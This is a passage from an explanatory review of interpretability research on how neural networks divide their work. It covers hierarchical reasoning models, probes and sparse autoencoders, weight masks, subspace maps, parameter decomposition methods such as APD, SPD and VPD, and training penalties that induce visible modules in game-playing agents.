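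The evidence for this is less direct than for Sudoku. A fall in valid paths shows that the wrong z_L does harm, but not that the model starts to draw the other maze's path. Both states encode the walls almost perfectly, so the wrong z_L might give the model false information about the layout. That would explain why replacing z_L did so much more damage than zeroing it for a single round, since the model may recover more easily from missing information than from false information.

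The choice of score also affected how important z_H appeared. Zeroing z_H in every round reduced the share of correct maze cells by only 0.8 percentage points, because most cells are walls or empty floor, but it reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 points.

HRM uses a separately trained model for each kind of puzzle, and these results come from one Sudoku model and one maze model. The difference in roles could be due to the puzzles or to chance in training. Repeating the tests on several models trained for the same puzzle would help settle this. Either way, the names "high-level" and "low-level" did not predict where to find the path.

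### Does the high level think globally?

If the high level plans and the low level handles details, changes to the high-level state should affect the whole grid, and changes to the low-level state should stay local. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested this on HRM and TRM. They added noise to the state of one cell v and measured how much every other part of the state changed:

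L(v) = (change near v) / (change everywhere).

If the total change is 10 and 4 of it is near the cell, L is 0.4. "Near" meant neighbouring cells along the path for mazes, the same 3 × 3 box for Sudoku, and the same coloured object for ARC-AGI.

The high level was at least as local as the low level for both models on all three kinds of puzzle. The difference was largest for TRM on mazes, where L was 0.580 for the high level and 0.032 for the low level. A random set of cells of the same size would give 0.026. Since TRM uses the same network for both levels, the difference must come from the states and inputs the network receives.

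The high-level changes did not always stay local. When Miyanishi and Morimura tracked them into TRM's next cycle, L fell to 0.039. Repeated updates can apparently combine many local changes into one that covers the whole maze.

This contradicts a simple version of the planner story, but z_H could still contain a plan. A model can store a complete route by marking each cell as on or off the path, and changing one mark would be a local change. The results fit well with Jolicoeur-Martineau's interpretation, since an answer grid also has one entry for each cell.

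### Looking for smaller parts inside the states

Rodrigues and Kang also looked for parts of the states that had specific jobs. They trained linear probes to read properties of the puzzle from each state, such as whether a digit broke the rule for its row. Many of the probes were about 90% accurate by the last round.

| Property | Probe on z_H | Probe on z_L |
|---|---|---|
| Digit repeated in its row | 88.3% | 88.2% |
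| Sudoku cell correct | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| Valid maze path | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| Start connected to goal | 94.5% | 92.3% |

Probes on the two states are almost equally accurate, even though replacing one state had a very different effect from replacing the other. The accuracies are also less impressive than they look. The model gets about 82% of Sudoku cells right, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would be right about as often. About 93% of the final maze paths are valid, so a probe that always predicted "valid" would do about as well as the actual probes.

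Next, Rodrigues and Kang deleted the direction that each probe used. For a direction w of length 1, the new state is

z ← z − (z·w)w.

This removes one of the 512 dimensions. On Sudoku and mazes, the effect was small and about the same as deleting a random direction. *H-Probes (2026)*, however, reports that in language models solving maths problems, deleting the directions used by its probes did more harm than deleting the same number of random ones.

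The HRM result leaves open whether the model uses the information, because the information may also lie along other directions. The maze probes suggest that information often does lie along several directions. When Rodrigues and Kang retrained the probe for dead ends, it reached similar accuracy each time but used almost unrelated directions in z_H.

They then passed a state through a sparse autoencoder, set 50 features to zero, and gave the reconstructed state back to the model. If the model relies mainly on a few features, removing the 50 most active ones should do more damage than removing 50 at random. These are the changes in percentage points.

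| Puzzle | 50 most active features removed | 50 random features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (correct cells) | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Mazes (valid paths) | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (correct coloured cells) | +1.27 | +1.28 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM spreads its computation across the state, without a small set of crucial features.

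A simpler explanation may be that the damage comes mainly from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the state, which affects both columns equally. One of their dictionaries had 2,048 features, of which 704 never activated and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. If they drew the 50 random features from the whole dictionary, about 44 would usually have been inactive already, so removing them should have done almost nothing. Comparing both columns with a reconstruction that has no features removed would show how much the features themselves matter.

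A follow-up test has the same problem. HRM's usual training method calculates gradients only for the last update of each state in a round. Rodrigues and Kang suspected that this might prevent clear features from forming, so they trained another Sudoku model with gradients through the whole round. Removing the most active features lowered that model's score by 29.64 points, and removing random ones lowered it by 29.63. A poor reconstruction would produce this pattern, in which the loss is large but hardly depends on which features are removed.

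### Does the model need two levels?

HRM's results drew a lot of attention, and several groups tried to find out which parts of its design produced them. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, first confirmed that the model performed well for its size. HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with the 41% claimed for public ones.

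The analysts then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and kept the rest of the training the same. A transformer of the same size came within about 5 points of HRM without tuning. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

Repeating the rounds mattered much more. Going from one round to two raised accuracy by 13 points, and going to eight doubled the one-round accuracy. Most of the benefit came from repeating rounds during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but allowed only one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

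Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the high-level module and doubled the low-level module from four layers to eight. The modified model matched or slightly exceeded the original's accuracy, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

Rodrigues and Kang found that a recurrent transformer with only one state solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM. Its best checkpoint solved 51.4% of the test puzzles, but the checkpoint one epoch later solved only 32.6%. They also used the released HRM without retraining it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that one state can be competitive, but poor evidence that it is better. A transformer of similar size without repeated rounds solved almost none of the puzzles.

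Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments show why it matters which part of the hierarchy researchers remove.

| Model | Networks | States | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2 | 2 | 55.0% |
| TRM | 1 | 2 | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks | 2 | 2 | 82.4% |
| TRM with one state | 1 | 1 | 71.9% |
| TRM with seven states | 1 | 7 | 77.6% |

Sharing one network between the levels improved accuracy by 5 points, while merging the two states lowered it by 15.5. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the drop to the model having to store its answer and its working notes in the same place. The one-state version still beat the original HRM, which fits the other studies' finding that a single state can match HRM, although a second state helps in a better-trained model.

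Separate networks may help on some puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate networks with the same total number of parameters. Shared networks did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku and on Conway's Game of Life, in which the model predicts how a pattern of cells will develop. The two did almost equally well on arithmetic.

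Details of training had much larger effects. In one experiment, Shakhvalieva and colleagues varied only which of the repeated updates received gradients. Two settings covered the same number of updates, but one scored 17.88% and the other 71.16% on arithmetic problems with larger answers than any in training. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, the gap is a good reason not to credit the hierarchy for a difference in performance between two models that were also trained differently.

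Rodrigues and Kang suggest that the hierarchy is still useful for interpretability because it gives researchers two states they can change separately. But TRM offers the same benefit with only one module. Miyanishi and Morimura perturbed its two states separately and measured different effects.

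## How are task partitions recovered from networks without declared modules?

Unlike TRM, most monolithic models don't have separate states that researchers can change one at a time. For a network like the warehouse robot's policy network, a researcher has to propose a way to divide it before testing whether the pieces do different jobs. Researchers have divided networks by individual weights, by activations, and by splitting weight matrices into sums of simpler matrices. The same network can seem undivided under one of these methods and clearly divided under another.

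### Masking individual weights

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) presents a way to find the weights that a trained network needs for one subtask. The method looks at weights rather than neurons because a neuron can simply pass signals along, so two computations can share it while using different weights.

The method has five steps.

1. Train the network on all its tasks, then freeze its weights.
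2. Give each weight wᵢ a trainable number lᵢ. The probability of keeping the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9.
3. Run the network on one subtask only. At each training step, draw bᵢ = 1 (keep) or bᵢ = 0 (delete) for every weight, and use bᵢwᵢ in its place.
4. Adjust the lᵢ to keep the answers right, while a penalty α Σᵢ lᵢ pushes all the probabilities down.
5. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5.

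The result is a binary mask. If training could also scale the weights, it might build a new function instead of revealing an existing one. If the penalty strength, α, is too low, the masks keep weights that the subtasks don't need, and the modules seem to overlap more than they do. If α is too high, the masks lose weights that the subtasks need. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the full task, raising α until accuracy began to fall, and then lowering it slightly.

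If a network can still perform a subtask after masking, the weights the mask kept are sufficient for that subtask. The researchers then invert the mask, deleting those weights, and test both subtasks again to find out whether the other subtask can do without them.

They first tried this on networks that add or multiply two numbers and output the last two digits of the result. Both operations use the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input selects the operation. They tested ordinary feedforward networks and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control their memory. These are the average accuracies (in %) over 10 runs.

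| Weights kept | Feedforward, adding | Feedforward, multiplying | LSTM, adding | LSTM, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition mask | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| All except the addition mask | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| Multiplication mask | 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| All except the multiplication mask | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

Each mask preserves its own operation and destroys the other, so the operations don't use identical weights. But inverting the masks, which deletes an operation's weights, shows that the separation is limited. Without multiplication's weights, the feedforward network can hardly add either, and the LSTM can hardly do either operation whichever set is deleted. This is partly because multiplication uses 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so deleting them removes far more of the network. The operations also share many weights in the input and output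 layers.

### The same function, learned twice

An efficient modular system should have specialised modules and reuse them whenever the same job recurs. To test for reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. A network could learn addition once and send both pairs through the same weights. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, since it couldn't otherwise share weights between them, while the LSTM received both pairs together and could process them in any order.

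| Weights kept | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except the mask for a + b | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except the mask for c + d | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

Guessing would score about 1%, so the LSTM shows an almost perfect double dissociation. It is much cleaner than the one between addition and multiplication, even though both halves perform addition. The networks had learned addition separately for each pair. Forcing the LSTM to process one pair after the other made little difference.

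Double dissociation can show that two tasks use separate weights, but those weights may still perform the same operation. This seriously complicates using it to find a division of labour. In these experiments, whether two tasks shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on what the network had to compute.

The method can detect sharing when it exists. The researchers copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, which made the two pairs indistinguishable within the hidden layers in between. The two masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

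In a further test, the researchers deleted only the hidden weights in one pair's mask and left the input and output layers whole. The network still scored around 90% on both pairs, apparently because it contained spare routes that could also add. A mask therefore identifies one set of weights that is enough for a task, but there may be others. Backup components cause the same problem in ordinary ablation.

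The masks are fairly stable. Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for each subtask in an image classifier, and the weights common to both made up 93% of the weights kept by either. To check whether masking changes how a network works, they also masked only its early layers or only its later ones. If the masked layers had switched to a different method, the unmasked layers should no longer have been able to use their output, but accuracy usually fell only slightly. The exception was a large feedforward network on the double-addition task, perhaps because masking cut off some of its redundant paths partway through.

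Networks also fail to reuse weights on tasks other than arithmetic. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Only the first layer needs to change between tasks, because it can undo the shuffling, and the researchers gave the network a fresh first layer for each task. Even so, less than 20% of the weights used for a new task came from earlier tasks until the network began to run out of free weights.

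Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring numbers from different places to the same weights in the same format, then send the results to different places. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also transform it. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments tests it directly.

A lack of reuse could also explain why networks struggle with new combinations of familiar instructions. The team trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP", then trained a mask on examples in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. Those examples still illustrated all the rules, so if a network applied general rules, they should have survived the masking. But accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply, and the LSTM's mask deleted almost half of the output weights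 for "JUMP". This suggests that particular combinations had their own weights. The test is harsh, though, because a weight that connects "jump" to the rule for "twice" has no use in examples where "jump" appears alone.

In image classifiers, the masks revealed weights that mattered for a single class. When the researchers trained a mask without any pictures of one class, accuracy on that class fell by 40% to 60% in a small network, with little effect on the other classes. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network often mistook aeroplanes for birds or ships, whose pictures also tend to have blue backgrounds.

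### From neurons to directions

Weight masks divide the machinery that does the computing. Other methods divide the activations it produces, and the simplest of these sorts the neurons by task. For each neuron, researchers measure how much its activity varies during task A and during task B, and calculate the fractional task variance:

F = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B).

If a neuron's variance is 0.9 during driving and 0.1 during sorting, its F is 0.8. A neuron that varies equally in both tasks has an F of 0. If the F values cluster near 1 and −1, the network seems to have a group of neurons for each task.

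Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues introduced this measure in 2019 for recurrent networks that perform many small tasks modelled on psychology experiments. Saha and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks with 256 neurons and 11 tasks. They compared Anti, a task that requires pointing away from a stimulus, with DM1, which requires pointing to the stronger of two stimuli. Neurons counted as specialised if F was above 0.5 or below −0.5. In a network that used the softplus function, which has no upper limit, 74% of neurons were specialised, compared with only 30% in a network that used tanh, which levels off at both ends. Results like these led Yang's team to conclude that tanh networks lack modular structure.

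But a division of labour can exist along directions that don't line up with neurons. Saha and colleagues therefore apply a matrix Q to the activations h and split the result into three blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest].

The first two blocks should contain what each task needs, and the third should contain everything else. Q can be one of three types, each more flexible than the last.

- **A permutation** only reorders the neurons, so it works if each task has its own.
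- **An orthogonal map** rotates the activations without changing lengths or angles. This would separate the tasks if one neuron held a + b and another held a − b.
- **An invertible map** can also stretch and skew them, within a limit. If one neuron holds a and another holds a + b, subtracting the first from the second gives b. The directions that recover a and b aren't at right angles, so a rotation alone can't separate them.

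For the recurrent networks, the researchers train Q together with two simple readouts, one of which has to solve task A from z_A and the other task B from z_B. This needs task labels and correct answers. They then run the network again, and at every time step they apply Q, set one block to zero, and convert the activations back. The double dissociation index sums up the damage:

DDI = max[0, min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B)].

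S_A and S_B are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own block is removed, and C_A and C_B are the drops when the other task's block is removed. In the warehouse robot's original ablation table, removing each module lowered accuracy on its own task by 55 or 57 points and on the other task by 2 points, so the index is 0.55 − 0.02 = 0.53. In the altered table, removing module B also lowered driving accuracy by 65 points, so the index is 0.

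These are the results for Anti and DM1.

| Division | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, sorted by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better assignment of the tanh network's neurons raised its score only to 0.08. The tanh network therefore has separable computations, but Yang's measure did not detect them because they are spread over the same neurons.

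The scores are more impressive than they may seem, because the index can't go much above 0.75 if removing a block reduces the network to guessing. The intact networks get over 95% right, and guessing scores 20% because an answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target on either side. Training doesn't always find the best map, though. Every rotation is an invertible map, so the best invertible map for the softplus network must score at least 0.73, but training found one that scored 0.70.

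The main limitation is that all these figures come from one pair of tasks, chosen because they have no computation in common. Saha and colleagues also compared DM1 with two variants, one that adds a delay and one that adds a cue about which stimuli to use. Even the best invertible maps scored no more than 0.05 on these pairs. These low scores are reassuring because they show that a flexible map can't separate just any two tasks. But they also mean that the method finds little to separate when tasks share most of their computation, as many real tasks do.

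A different experiment used 10 tanh networks that received noisy motion and colour signals at the same time and had to report whichever one a cue specified. Invertible maps gave a dissociation, with 15 dimensions for each task, but neurons and rotations did not.

| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

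The index is about 0.28, out of a maximum of roughly 0.37 because guessing gets half the answers right. The last row shows that the partition is incomplete, since both tasks also depend on the part that belongs to neither.

The researchers checked whether a map this flexible could create a dissociation by itself. Random maps that stretched the activations just as much scored about 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. They also tested the effect of removing the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion, and another for colour. Each direction explained about 77% of the variance in what it predicted, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. As with probes, being able to read information from the activations doesn't show that the network uses it.

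Saha and colleagues ran ablation tests only on their recurrent networks. For the larger vision and language models, their evidence comes mainly from retrieval, which checks whether similar inputs end up close together in the right subspace. Yet they state in their abstract that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, dissociate under ablation.

For these models, the researchers needed paired inputs instead of task answers. Their image pairs showed either the same scene in different artistic styles or different scenes in the same style. Training pulled same-scene pairs together in the content subspace and same-style pairs together in the style subspace. In the Swin-Base vision model with an invertible map, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share its style as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace.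 The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. With a permutation instead, both ratios were close to 1, so individual neurons did not separate style from content.

Invertible maps also separated syntax from meaning in three language models, while permutations did much worse. These results show that the information is separable, but not that a model would still recognise objects after losing its style subspace or understand a sentence after losing its syntax subspace. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests of this kind as a next step.

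### Splitting weights into sums

A binary mask either keeps or deletes a whole weight, so it cannot separate the parts of a weight that different tasks use. Suppose a weight of 5 in the robot's network is the sum of 3 used for driving and 2 used for sorting. Parameter decomposition looks for such sums across the whole network, without requiring the tasks to be specified in advance.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach with a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD. It treats all the network's weights as one long vector θ and splits it into components:

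θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input and each as simple as possible. A simple component here spans few layers and has low rank. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single direction, like the very small experts that Ternovtsii and Bilak built.

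For each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the k components with the largest effects and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the rest. Researchers must choose k in advance, although they usually won't know how many parts a real network uses.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they thought they knew the right answer. One squeezes five features through two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them:

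x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W handles one feature, so a correct decomposition has five components with one column each. Standard methods of factoring a matrix could find at most two components, because W has only two rows. APD found all five, and they pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too small.

Another network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each function must use several neurons and each neuron must contribute to several functions. APD found a component for each function, even when the researchers spread the neurons over two layers. Some components also computed part of another function, especially in the two-layer network.

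Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the fixed k with a test of whether each part can be removed. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

A small trained network predicts how important each piece is for the current input, with a score g from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, a piece with g = 0.6 keeps at least 60% of its strength, and a piece with g = 0 can disappear completely. The network's output has to stay the same whatever the random numbers are. A penalty on g makes SPD treat as many pieces as possible as unimportant.

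The next table compares the two methods on the networks that compress features through a bottleneck. A perfect decomposition would score 1 for both direction and size.

| Network | APD direction | APD size | SPD direction | SPD size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

SPD also succeeded when the researchers added a layer that passes its two inputs on unchanged, while APD failed. SPD found five pieces for the features and two for the extra layer. It could use up to 20 pieces per matrix, but the unnecessary ones shrank to almost nothing.

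APD divided the output matrix of the network that computes 100 functions into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD instead found 50 pieces that are active together on every input, which makes them a single part. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a poor choice of k. But they were originally unsure of the right answer, so this part of the test is a weaker check than the others. SPD also split the matrix by function when its penalty was too strong. A forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team's next paper, attributes that result to a mathematical bug.

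*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes local loss landscape decomposition, which splits a network into parts that reconstruct the gradients for individual inputs instead of the weights.

### From toy networks to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the same group (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended SPD to a complete language model. Their new method, VPD, adds an adversary to SPD's random tests. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so a method that only ever deletes all the unimportant pieces together could wrongly ignore both, even though deleting just one changes the output by 5. Random deletions may miss combinations like this in a large network, so VPD searches for the multipliers that do the most damage and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

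This requirement also prevents a method from inventing a separate component for every training example and using only that component for that example. Such components would produce perfect output but have nothing to do with how the network works. If the supposedly unused components can be switched on in any combination, they will interfere with one another and spoil the output.

VPD's objective has five terms. Two penalise changes in the output, one under random deletions and the other under adversarial ones. A third penalises high importance scores, and a fourth discourages pieces from being important on too many inputs. The last keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original weights.

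The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of which are outside the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. It is the largest network in the three papers, but gpt-oss-20b is about 300 times larger. VPD split the smaller model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were in use, and an average of 205 mattered for each token.

Many of the pieces have recognisable functions. One responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or". Some functions span several of the model's built-in parts. Each layer has several attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces that makes several heads attend to the most recent tokens, although interpretability researchers often treat each head as a unit. When they removed one of the pair, attention to those tokens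 fell sharply. They also changed which emoticons the model predicted by editing what a single piece writes.

The number of pieces in use doesn't seem to depend much on how many the researchers allow. When they repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, by a slightly stricter count than before. Under the same test, transcoders, which imitate a layer with a dictionary of sparse features, used almost all the features they were given. The stable count is encouraging, but it doesn't establish whether the partition is unique.

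The decomposition is only approximate. The language model's average cross-entropy loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94 when the model keeps only the pieces with an importance above 0 for each token. The original model had about the same loss after 12% of its training, so the discarded pieces collectively matter.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that an adversary can do much more damage by changing only the supposedly unimportant pieces. The KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions, which would be 0 if they were the same, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. They argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, because an adversary can exploit random noise in circuits that are otherwise idle. That seems reasonable, but they don't know how much robustness is enough, and they expect that a better method could achieve substantially more.

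A bigger problem for finding a task partition is that the pieces are much smaller than tasks. Each belongs to a single weight matrix, and a task could involve hundreds. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to cluster pieces that tend to be important together, but they rarely used it and didn't tune it carefully. Some pieces also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. The method can therefore suggest what a task is made of, but researchers still have to work out which pieces belong to which task.

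### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What researchers must supply | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weight masks | Examples of each subtask and a penalty strength | Missing spare routes, or mistaking two copies of a function for different functions |
| Task variance | A task label for each trial | Missing computations that share neurons, or treating activity as use |
| Subspace maps | Task labels and answers, or paired inputs, and the size of each subspace | Missing the best map, or treating readable information as information the network uses |
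| APD | The number of active components | Dividing parts wrongly when that number is wrong |
| SPD and VPD | A maximum number of pieces and several penalty strengths | Dismissing pieces that matter in some combinations, or leaving one job scattered over many pieces |

Methods that need task labels can only test divisions that researchers have already thought of. If a network divides its work by input position, training one mask for addition and another for multiplication won't reveal that. Parameter decomposition could, because it doesn't start with a list of tasks.

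Labels do help when a network always does two jobs together. In the discussion of the forum post, one of VPD's developers conceded that the method would have trouble separating many circuits that are all active on every token. A mask can sometimes separate such jobs because researchers can train it on one output at a time. Csordás and colleagues separated the two additions this way in an LSTM that received both pairs of numbers at once.

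Bushnaq and colleagues also object that learned masks show only that a network still works when one particular set of weights is removed, not that it works when only some of those weights are removed or when they are weakened. They think such masks are very unlikely to survive an adversary. This suspicion is reasonable, since in their own results even a decomposition trained against an adversary failed when the adversarial search ran longer.

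## Can agents be built so that their division of labour is visible?

Researchers can train a network so that its parts are easy to find, instead of searching for them after training. They have tried penalising long connections, making groups of neurons compete for inputs, and giving each module its own reward.

### Penalising long connections

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave every neuron in a policy network a position on an imaginary plane. Each layer sits one unit above the last, and its neurons are spread over a width of one unit. Training then adds a cost for the weights:

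L = λ Σ log((dᵢⱼ − dₛ)|wᵢⱼ| + 1).

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between neurons i and j, wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting them, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and dₛ is 0.95. The distance is 1 for a connection that goes straight up and about 1.41 for one that also crosses the full width. Before scaling by λ, a weight of 2 adds 0.10 to the penalty in the first case and 0.66 in the second. The logarithm also makes the penalty smaller for a few large weights than for many small ones with the same total. For example, two full-width weights of 1 together add 0.76.

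A neuron's starting position is arbitrary, so a useful connection might be long by chance. At intervals during training, the method therefore takes the 10 neurons in each layer with the largest total weights. It tries swapping each with every other neuron in the layer, and makes the swap that most reduces the penalty for long connections. Connections move with their neurons, so a swap changes the penalty but not what the network computes.

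Soligo and colleagues trained agents on three small grid games. In Dynamic Obstacles, the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. A second game adds a third dimension. In Go to Key, the agent has to reach the correct one of two keys. The network receives the positions of objects relative to the agent. They first trained the network with the penalty, then deleted the smallest weights and trained it further without the penalty.

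As the penalty increased, the networks separated into one module for moving left and right and another for moving up and down. In the three-dimensional game, they also formed a third module for moving forward and backward. In Go to Key, both modules kept using the input that identifies the correct key, which both need.

This table shows the average cost at the point where the modules emerged.

| Game | Fall in return | Reduction in parameters |
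|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Obstacles | 11.4% | 90.5% |
| Dynamic Obstacles in 3D | 12.5% | 96.5% |
| Go to Key | 0.8% | 89% |

The return here is the share of games the agent wins.

Dividing the work by direction may suit obstacles badly. An obstacle blocks a move to the left only if it is immediately to the agent's left and in the same row, and a module that receives only horizontal positions can't check the row. At high penalties, the networks also relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. So besides revealing how an agent divides its work, the penalty can produce a simpler agent that ignores part of the task.

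### Finding the modules and switching them off

People can see the modules in a drawing of such a small network, but larger networks need an automatic method. The Louvain algorithm starts with every neuron in its own group and moves neurons between groups as long as this raises Q, the measure of structural modularity. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process.

Louvain's groups did not match the visible modules. Q compares a network with a random one in which any two neurons could be connected, but these networks connect only neighbouring layers. A module that runs through every layer therefore looks too sparse, and Louvain cuts it into pieces. An input that feeds many neurons can also pull parts of different modules into one group.

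An earlier version of the work, *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used spectral clustering instead. This method puts the connection strengths into a matrix and calculates its eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that the matrix only rescales. If a network consists of two halves with weak connections between them, the second eigenvector typically has positive entries for neurons in one half and negative entries for those in the other. But the method is slow for large networks, and researchers must choose the number of modules in advance.

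Soligo and colleagues later modified the Louvain algorithm. Their version groups the non-input neurons first, then adds each input to the group it connects to most strongly. It then merges neighbouring groups as long as this raises the sum of two scores. The first, isolation, is the fraction of a group's total connection weight that stays inside it. The second measures how well the groups match a separate grouping based on which neurons' activations rise and fall together.

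With λ at 0.05, the modified algorithm raised average isolation from 0.70 to 0.92 and agreement from 0.28 to 0.57. The algorithm merges groups to raise these scores, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Switching the modules off is a more independent test.

Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50. These are the results for one Go to Key agent trained with a strong penalty.

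| | Up or down moves | Left or right moves | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing disabled | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| Up/down module disabled | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| Left/right module disabled | 97% | 3% | 39% |

In an agent with a weaker penalty, the separation was less complete. Disabling its left/right module only reduced those moves from 50% to 28%.

The table shows a clean double dissociation but gives little information about what the modules compute. Each module includes the outputs for its own moves, so large negative parameters would suppress those moves almost regardless of how the module normally selects between them.

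Reversing the sign of every parameter in a module is more informative. In the same agent, up and down moves led to 37 successes for every failure before the reversal and 103 failures for every success after it. This suggests the module had been steering the agent in the right direction as well as making the moves available.

Soligo and colleagues also argue that the remaining modules still make good decisions when one is disabled, because the share of moves that end in failure doesn't rise in the obstacle games. But an agent with a disabled module makes many more moves per game. In the 3D game, disabling the forward/backward module lowered the failure rate per move but raised the share of games lost from 23% to 60%. Many of those games may have been impossible to win without moving forward or backward. A fairer test would include only games that the agent could win with its remaining moves.

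The method also made a bad strategy visible. In Pong, where the paddle moves along only one axis, training produced a single small module. It could win every game with 37 parameters, compared with 435 in the ordinary network. Its strong connections to the opponent's position showed that the agent was relying on the opponent, which always follows the ball. An opponent with a different strategy could therefore defeat the agent. Agents trained without this input could still win every game. Other researchers had already found the same flaw in Pong agents, so this result shows that the method can expose a known problem, but not yet that it can find new ones.

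### Making groups of neurons compete

The sparse competitive modules of Rossigneux and Haroun put no penalty on the connections. Groups of neurons in the same layer compete for each input, and the group with the largest activations wins. For group k, the method measures the overall size of the activations, Eₖ, and converts it to a share:

qₖ = exp(Eₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Eⱼ/τ).

A smaller τ gives the strongest group a larger share. Training then minimises

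L = average of H(q) − H(average of q),

where H is entropy. With four groups, L is 0 if every input goes to the same group, and also 0 if every input is shared equally among all four. It reaches its minimum of −ln 4 ≈ −1.39 when each input has one clear winner and the groups win equally often. Nothing in L tells the network which inputs belong together.

The groups can also compete for neurons. In this version, the neurons lie on a ring, and each group has a bell-shaped region whose width can change during training. The total width is fixed, so one group's region can widen only if others narrow.

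Rossigneux and Haroun tested the method on image classifiers, not agents. These are the results for four groups in the second of three fully connected hidden layers. The last column is the mutual information between the image's class and the winning group, which can't exceed 1.39.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-100 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Weights forced into clusters | 57.7% | 0.05 |
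| Competing groups | 57.8% | 0.65 |

On CIFAR-100, another image dataset, competition between groups raised mutual information from 0.11 to 0.49 with no loss of accuracy. Its advantage over a trained router grew with the number of groups. With 16 groups, competition reached 56.8% accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 51.0% for the router.

The divisions were also somewhat consistent between networks. Classes that shared a group in a four-group network also shared one in a separately trained eight-group network 28% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance.

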